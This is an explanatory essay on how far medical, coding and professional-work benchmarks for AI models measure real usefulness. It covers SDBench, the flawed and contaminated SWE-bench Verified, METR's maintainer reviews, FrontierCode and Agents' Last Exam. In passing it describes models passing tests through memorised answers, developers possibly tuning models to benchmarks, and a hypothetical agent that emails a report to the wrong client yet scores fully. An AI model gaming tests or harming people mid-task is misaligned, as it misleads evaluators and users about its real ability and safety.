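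SDBench also differs from a clinic in ways that probably help the model. The Gatekeeper answers every precise question truthfully and in clinical language, while a real patient might not admit to drinking hand sanitizer. The participants in the Oxford study knew everything in their scenario and still failed to pass it on. Every patient in the journal cases also has something wrong, so the test can't measure false alarms. Suppose 10 in 1,000 people who come to hospital with a headache have bleeding around the brain. A system that catches nine of them and wrongly suspects bleeding in 5% of the other 990 would raise about 50 false alarms, but it could still do very well on SDBench.

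Psychiatry is a harder test of interviewing, because so much of the evidence comes from the conversation. In the simulated consultations of *MentalHospital* (2026), 14 medical trainees beat the strongest specialised medical model, Baichuan-M2, by an average of 27 percentage points on five objective measures, and eight experts beat it by 37. The experts scored 4.25 for professional interviewing, while the best language model scored 3.72. The best models did better than the experts on expressed empathy, diagnostic rigour and choice of treatment. These results suggest that a model may reason well about the information a patient gives and still be worse than clinicians at getting that information. They don't contradict Microsoft's results, since the specialty and the models differ.

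### Closer to real patients

Each of these designs leaves a different part of a doctor's work to the model:

| Design | What the model has to do | What it does not have to do |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Recognise the answer to a complete, tidy case | Think of the possibilities, gather the facts |
| MedQA without options | Produce the answer | Gather the facts |
| Hospital notes | Find what matters in untidy records | Talk to the patient |
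| Oxford study | Get facts from a member of the public, give advice the person can use | Examine anyone, order tests |
| SDBench | Choose questions and tests, decide when to stop | Cope with vague or false answers, recognise healthy people |

An experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026, used the records of 76 real emergency patients. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, reports that OpenAI's o1 gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it in 67.1% of cases at triage, against 55.3% for physicians. That is 51 patients versus 42, a difference of only nine. *In real world test an AI model did better than ER doctors*, from The Public's Radio, points out that the model had only text, while doctors also use images, sounds and nonverbal cues.

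The comment also lists trials in which doctors worked with a model. These partly repeat the Oxford result, since doctors, too, sometimes failed to benefit from a model that outperformed them. In a 2024 trial with written cases, doctors working alone scored 74% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors with GPT-4 scored 76%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In a second trial, on managing patients, doctors scored 35.7% without the model and 43.0% with it, close to the 43.7% the model scored alone.

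The NOHARM benchmark measures the safety of models' medical recommendations using 100 real requests by family doctors for a specialist's advice. Across 31 models, the recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases. Safety scores correlated only moderately with scores on medical knowledge, so exam results are only a limited guide to which model is safer.

The most informative evidence comes from patients whose care the model could affect. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Robert Korom and colleagues studied nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics in Kenya. Some clinicians had a tool, based on an OpenAI model, that read their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Doctors who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. OpenAI helped to run the study,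 which found no clear difference in how patients felt later. The clinicians still interviewed and examined patients themselves, which avoided the step where the Oxford participants had lost so much information.

Microsoft's system has not yet had such a test. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the *Science* study did not establish any effect on patients. The company has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. EconoTimes described it in October as planned, while 박 described it as already under way. Some of those patients will presumably have nothing serious, so the study could measure false alarms, which SDBench can't.

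## Coding tests and work that someone must accept

In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever described two students of competitive programming to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves every problem there is, memorises the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for about 100 hours and also does really well. Sutskever asked which would have the better career. Patel chose the second, and Sutskever agreed. Sutskever thinks language models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every contest problem ever set and then generate more.

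Sutskever wanted to explain why models did so well on hard tests while their economic impact lagged far behind. In his example, a user asks a model to fix a bug, and the model introduces a new one. When the user points this out, the model apologises and brings back the old bug. He suggested that developers choose training tasks that resemble the tests because they want good scores at release. He also suggested that models apply too little of what they learn from those tasks to other work.

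The reasoning about the students is sound as far as it goes. If

contest score = talent + benefit from practice

and two students have the same score, the one who practised less has more talent. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found something similar with school arithmetic, where newer models led older ones only until all of them had the same practice. But the student who drilled isn't necessarily a bad programmer, and developers can drill a model on far more than contests, as Patel pointed out. A model with 10,000 hours of practice in every part of a job might do the job well without any talent in this sense.

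### Bug reports with faulty tests

Until early 2026, the usual test of a model's programming was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems, mostly bug reports, from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write a patch (a set of changes to the code). A program then runs tests that the model hasn't seen. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The rest passed before and should still pass, which checks that the patch didn't break something else.

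OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 problems from an older collection and remove the unfair ones. It stopped using the test in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved reliably in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

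Most of the flawed tests were too strict. In one problem, a user wants a tool to read type hints in Python code. The tests require a function called "get_annotation", but that name isn't in the user's report, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. Other tests covered more than the report did. One fix had resolved three separate bugs in a mathematics library, and the tests checked all three, but the model received the report on only one.

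About 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full set, are flawed. If nobody could pass them without luck or inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best reported score was already 80.9%. Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated that only 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty. The 82 flawed problems alone exceed that range for the full set, so the difference can't be explained by OpenAI auditing only problems that were hard for a strong model, where unfair tests would be more common.

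The other fault was contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called "edit_only" that the problem description didn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that the project had added this parameter around version 4.1. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from one of the original fixes word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of another fix when given only the problem's ID number.

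The errors both lowered and raised scores, and they interacted. Someone who knows about "edit_only" can pass an unfair test that an equally good programmer would fail. In that case the model may well have deserved to pass, but it passed only because it had seen the answer. The best score had risen by six points in six months, or 30 problems. GPT-5.2 solved about that many near-impossible problems, so exposure alone could account for a gain of that size, though nobody has shown that it did.

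OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken too. Some have the opposite fault, with tests so loose that an incomplete fix passes. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound ones would score at most 70%, so at least ten points of the 80.3% must have come from broken tasks.

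### Whether a maintainer would merge the code

Before a patch that passes the tests can become part of a real project, a maintainer (one of the people responsible for the project) reads the code and decides whether to merge it. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports a study by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects reviewed patches by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each patch.

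They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had actually merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. This is useful to know, because it shows how much such decisions depend on who makes them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time got

0.34 / 0.68 = 0.50

or half the human rate. Even after this correction, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 points lower than their test scores, and METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Without the correction the gap was 35 points.

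Some patches failed review because the code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something the tests didn't cover, or didn't really fix the bug. The main improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, where GPT-5 was clearly weaker than Anthropic's models.

A human programmer whose patch is turned down usually gets comments and tries again, but the models had one attempt. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do, and thinks better instructions could close much of it. To check whether maintainers were turning down good patches over details, METR also counted every patch that a maintainer considered more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The models' scores were still about half their test scores, even though the maintainers had agreed to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

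### FrontierCode

A benchmark could apply the maintainers' standard from the start. Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent called Devin, published one in June 2026. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe how maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote 150 tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each. For every task they listed what they would check in a review. Some items are blockers, which would stop them from merging the code, and the others concern qualities such as readability. The score for a solution is

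score = 0 if it fails any blocker, otherwise the weighted share of all items it meets

Programs do most of the checks that can be done in code, and a language model judges style. One check takes the tests that the evaluated model wrote and runs them on the old, broken code. They should fail, since a test that passes there can't detect the bug. The maintainers also looked for gaps in the checks by trying to get good marks with deliberately bad solutions.

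In one task, the model has to write a function that prints warnings and use it everywhere in the program. Claude Opus 4.8 did this, except that for multi-line warnings it used the function only for the first line and printed the rest the old way. The user would see no difference, but the maintainer counted it as a blocker because if someone later changed where warnings go, each of those messages would be split between two places.

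Many programmers would probably leave that as a comment for the next round rather than reject the patch. Maintainers rejected a third of METR's human-written patches, so a list by one maintainer surely reflects some personal taste. Readers can at least see from the list what raises the score, and code that will cause trouble in a year is a real problem that ordinary tests miss.

Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the 100 hardest and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. That works out to roughly 87% on the easiest 50, 55% on the middle 50 and 13% on the hardest 50. With the same graders, the model could therefore have appeared able to do most of the tasks or few of them, depending on which ones Cognition used for its headline score.

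The current version came out in October 2026. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks, 43% more blockers and more criteria for thoroughness, meaning things a good programmer would do without being told. If a report describes a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a neighbouring piece of code, a thorough programmer fixes both. All the models lost points compared with version 1.1, but some lost far more than others:

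| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The gap between the top and bottom rows grew from about 10 points to 28. Weaker models may depend more on complete instructions, but the larger tasks could also have widened the gap.

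Claude Fable 5.2 followed in November with 49.1%, the best score in the comparison that accompanied Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The share of its patches that clear every blocker, and that a maintainer could therefore merge, is at least as high as the score, because those patches can still lose points for style. If they earned 90% of the points on average, the share would be 0.491 / 0.9, or about 55%.

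Contamination should matter less here than on SWE-bench Verified. Cognition keeps the tasks private, and in 80% of them the reference solution differs from the one the project adopted, so remembering the original fix would not be enough. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, Cognition also gives zero to any run in which the model looked up the solution online.

### Three tests of other occupations

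Programmers can test a patch by running it, which isn't possible with a marketing plan or an architect's drawing. Three benchmarks take different approaches to this problem.

OpenAI's GDPval (September 2025) has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP, according to *DAYJOB* (2026), a later benchmark of healthcare and finance work. Professionals wrote the tasks and also completed each one. *ShellBench* (2026) explains that experts then compare the professional's work with the model's without knowing which is which. The Remote Labor Index (October 2025) uses about 250 projects that freelancers had completed for paying clients on Upwork, and human graders decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version.

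Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) designed *Agents' Last Exam* to avoid relying on human graders. More than 250 experts contributed projects they had already finished, many of which had taken days or weeks. The benchmark had 1,490 tasks in 55 fields when it appeared in June 2026, and 150 of the tasks are public. For most tasks, a script compares the model's result with the expert's. In a typical manufacturing task, the model writes instructions for a machine that cuts a metal part. The score is zero if the cutting tool would collide with something, and otherwise depends on how closely the part's surface matches the intended one.

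| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Agents' Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where tasks come from | Professionals in high-GDP sectors | Paid freelance projects | Projects that experts had finished |
| Tasks | 1,320 (220 released) | About 250 | 1,490 (150 released) |
| Fields covered, out of 55 | 16 | 14 | 55 |
| Who or what grades | Experts who compare two versions | People who decide if a client would accept it | Mostly scripts |
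| Best result at launch | 47.6% as good as the professional's or better | 2.5% accepted | 24.0% fully correct |

When GDPval launched, Claude Opus 4.1 had the best result. In December 2025 OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2, which would mean that experts usually found its work at least as good as a professional's. The 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index amounts to about six projects. That result is from agents of late 2025, so it is too old to be much of a guide to current ones.

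GPT-5.5 set the launch record on Agents' Last Exam, working in OpenAI's Codex software. Its results on the three levels of difficulty were:

| Level | Tasks | Fully correct | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7% |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Last-Exam | 38 | 0.0% | 11.2% |

Benchmark scores generally rise and fall together, a pattern confirmed with latent factor models, but their levels can differ widely. The same system scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, an older test whose tasks need only the command line.

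The data company Snorkel AI hosts the leaderboard, and the best score there has nearly doubled since June. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, an archived page, lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 38.2% and GPT-6 Astra at 34.2% on 147 public tasks. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, the current page, lists them at 43.4% and 42.6% on 122 tasks, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first at 45.9%. In numbers of tasks, the change of version looks different:

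| | 147 tasks | 122 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 56 correct | about 53 correct |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 50 correct | about 52 correct |

The models solved about as many tasks as before, but from a list with 25 fewer. The missing tasks may have been broken or just very hard, but either way most of the apparent gain between the two pages comes from the shorter list. The rise from 24.0% to 38.2% is better evidence of progress because those two lists were nearly the same length, but both scores come from the public tasks, which developers have been able to study since June. With 122 tasks, the margin of error is also about nine points either way, so the order of the top models means little.

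### How 2.5% and 47.6% can both be right

Suppose a model prepares a workbook of 30 financial figures and gets one wrong. An expert who compares it with a colleague's version might still prefer it if the colleague's is harder to read or also has a mistake. A client might accept it or send it back. A script that requires all 30 figures to be correct would fail it. Grupen and colleagues' legal tasks are also graded all-or-nothing.

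A preference is also relative. If two people are equally good, experts will prefer each one's work half the time, whether both are excellent or both are mediocre. Ties complicate this a little, because GDPval's figure counts them in the model's favour. If a tenth of the comparisons between equals end in a tie, each side gets

0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55

so 47.6% means somewhat worse than the professionals, and 70.9% means clearly better on these tasks. Neither figure shows whether the work was good enough to use. A test of acceptance does, but its 100% mark is less solid than it looks. The Remote Labor Index projects had all satisfied a client once, and so had METR's human patches, a third of which failed when somebody else reviewed them.

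Grading doesn't fully explain the low scores. On the hardest level of Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.5 averaged only 11.2% even with partial credit, so it usually fell well short of full marks. The tasks are also harder and need different tools. Many of the Upwork projects involve design, audio or video, and 34% of the public tasks in Agents' Last Exam call mainly for software with a graphical interface, such as a program for 3D models. The agents rarely used such software and instead wrote small programs, which often weren't enough to complete the task.

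Sun and colleagues sorted the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's Claude Code and found that in about three quarters of them, the model had misunderstood the task or chosen the wrong approach. They infer that the main obstacle was a lack of specialised knowledge, not trouble carrying out the steps. Models that score about 90% on graduate-level science questions may still lack this knowledge, because a multiple-choice question about metalworking seldom depends on which program a machinist would open first, and people write less about such practical details than about the science.

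### What happens at work

The people who use a model every day don't need a benchmark to find out whether it helps. In early 2025, METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source programmers slower, although the best models could already solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. Some simple arithmetic shows how both could be true. If a task takes a person T hours, a model succeeds with probability p, and giving it the task and checking the result take c hours, then the average saving is

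time saved = p · T − c

because the person has to do the failed tasks anyway. With p = 0.5, a three-hour task and half an hour of checking, the saving is an hour. But if a maintainer would accept only half of the solutions that pass the tests, p is 0.25 and the saving drops to 15 minutes. Another quarter of an hour spent on checking would remove it.

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, from November 2026, OpenAI estimates that in October the agents its staff used completed without help 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. If a task would take a person three hours and checking the agent's work takes half an hour, those rates would save an average of nearly two hours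 per monitoring task and 15 minutes per coding task.

These tasks came up in real work, so no examiner had picked them for being easy to grade. But the researchers chose which tasks to hand over, and they presumably kept back those that looked hopeless, which raises the success rate. As they came to trust the agents, they probably handed over harder tasks, which lowers it. In that case, the agents improved by more than the figures show. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices, but few companies would spend that much on a tool that mostly wasted their employees' time.

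Success at a task may add little to a company's final output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose research MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

It would be easy to conclude that most of the extra code was worthless, but the first two figures don't require that. Before a release, someone also has to decide what to build, review the code, test it and talk to users. Suppose that writing code takes up 36% of the work and becomes 2.8 times as fast, while the rest stays the same. The time for a release falls to

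0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8 = 0.77

of what it was, which allows 1 / 0.77 = 1.3 times as many releases. A rise of 180% in coding and 30% in releases is therefore what one would expect if all the code were good and coding were about a third of the job. The flat downloads are harder to explain in this way. Perhaps the additional releases were less useful, or perhaps people only have time for so many programs. The 180% is also the top of a range, so the two figures may not describe the same programmers.

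Sutskever's explanation and this one predict different things. If models learn mostly to pass tests, higher scores will do little to increase releases. If the work people still have to do is limiting releases, they should increase once models can also review code and decide what to build. The research so far can't distinguish between the two explanations, and both may be partly right.

### Whether these are exams too

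A sceptic could say that FrontierCode and Agents' Last Exam are still exams, because someone chose the tasks, wrote the instructions and gathered the files. At work, much of the difficulty is in finding out what the client wants and noticing that a file is missing.

Benchmark tasks are often better specified than real work. GDPval's expert graders considered 89% of its released tasks well specified, a higher share than most employees would report for their managers' requests. Agents' Last Exam accepts a task only once its author has supplied a description, the input files, the software, the expected result and a way of grading it. Because grading must be automatic, the benchmark also excludes some kinds of work. Sun and colleagues consider "Design an RPG game with monsters" unsuitable because there is nothing to compare the result with, though game designers are mostly paid for this kind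 of work. They prefer a task in which the model has to reproduce an existing game, because a script can check the result.

These tests also cover less than they seem to. Agents' Last Exam covers all 55 fields on its own list, but that list leaves out sectors whose main work isn't digital, so it doesn't include nursing, cooking or plumbing. Within a field, the tasks cover only work that one person can do alone at a computer. If that is half of an accountant's job, and half of that work comes with clear enough instructions to make a task, a perfect score would apply to only a quarter of the job.

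The choice of tasks can also reflect a benchmark's purpose. *JobBench* (2026) objects that benchmarks such as GDPval select work for its economic value, and so measure how far AI could replace people. It instead uses 130 tasks from 35 occupations that experts said they would most like to hand over. A model could do well on one benchmark and badly on the other, and both scores could be correct.

The objection is weaker against FrontierCode. Its task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, and its thoroughness criteria deduct points for things the description doesn't mention. The model has to find these in the existing code, as a new employee would. The objection is even weaker against OpenAI's October figures, which come from tasks that nobody wrote as a test.

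A patch that a maintainer would merge, or a set of instructions that cuts the part correctly, is useful in itself, whereas a correct answer on the bar exam is useful only as a sign of something else. If a model produces such work half the time on one kind of task, a user can expect about the same on similar tasks without a theory of intelligence. But it is hard to know which tasks are similar. OpenAI's agents ranged from 25% to 79% within a single company.

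Developers can train their models specifically for these benchmarks too, and the jump from 23.3% to 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro suggests that they may have. If the models practice on real jobs, some of that practice should be useful in its own right, but it will mostly improve what the graders check. *ShellBench* lists seven benchmarks of professional work, including GDPval, and only one of them, AutomationBench, includes tasks that test safety. On the other six, an agent that finishes a report but also emails it to the wrong client could still get full marks.
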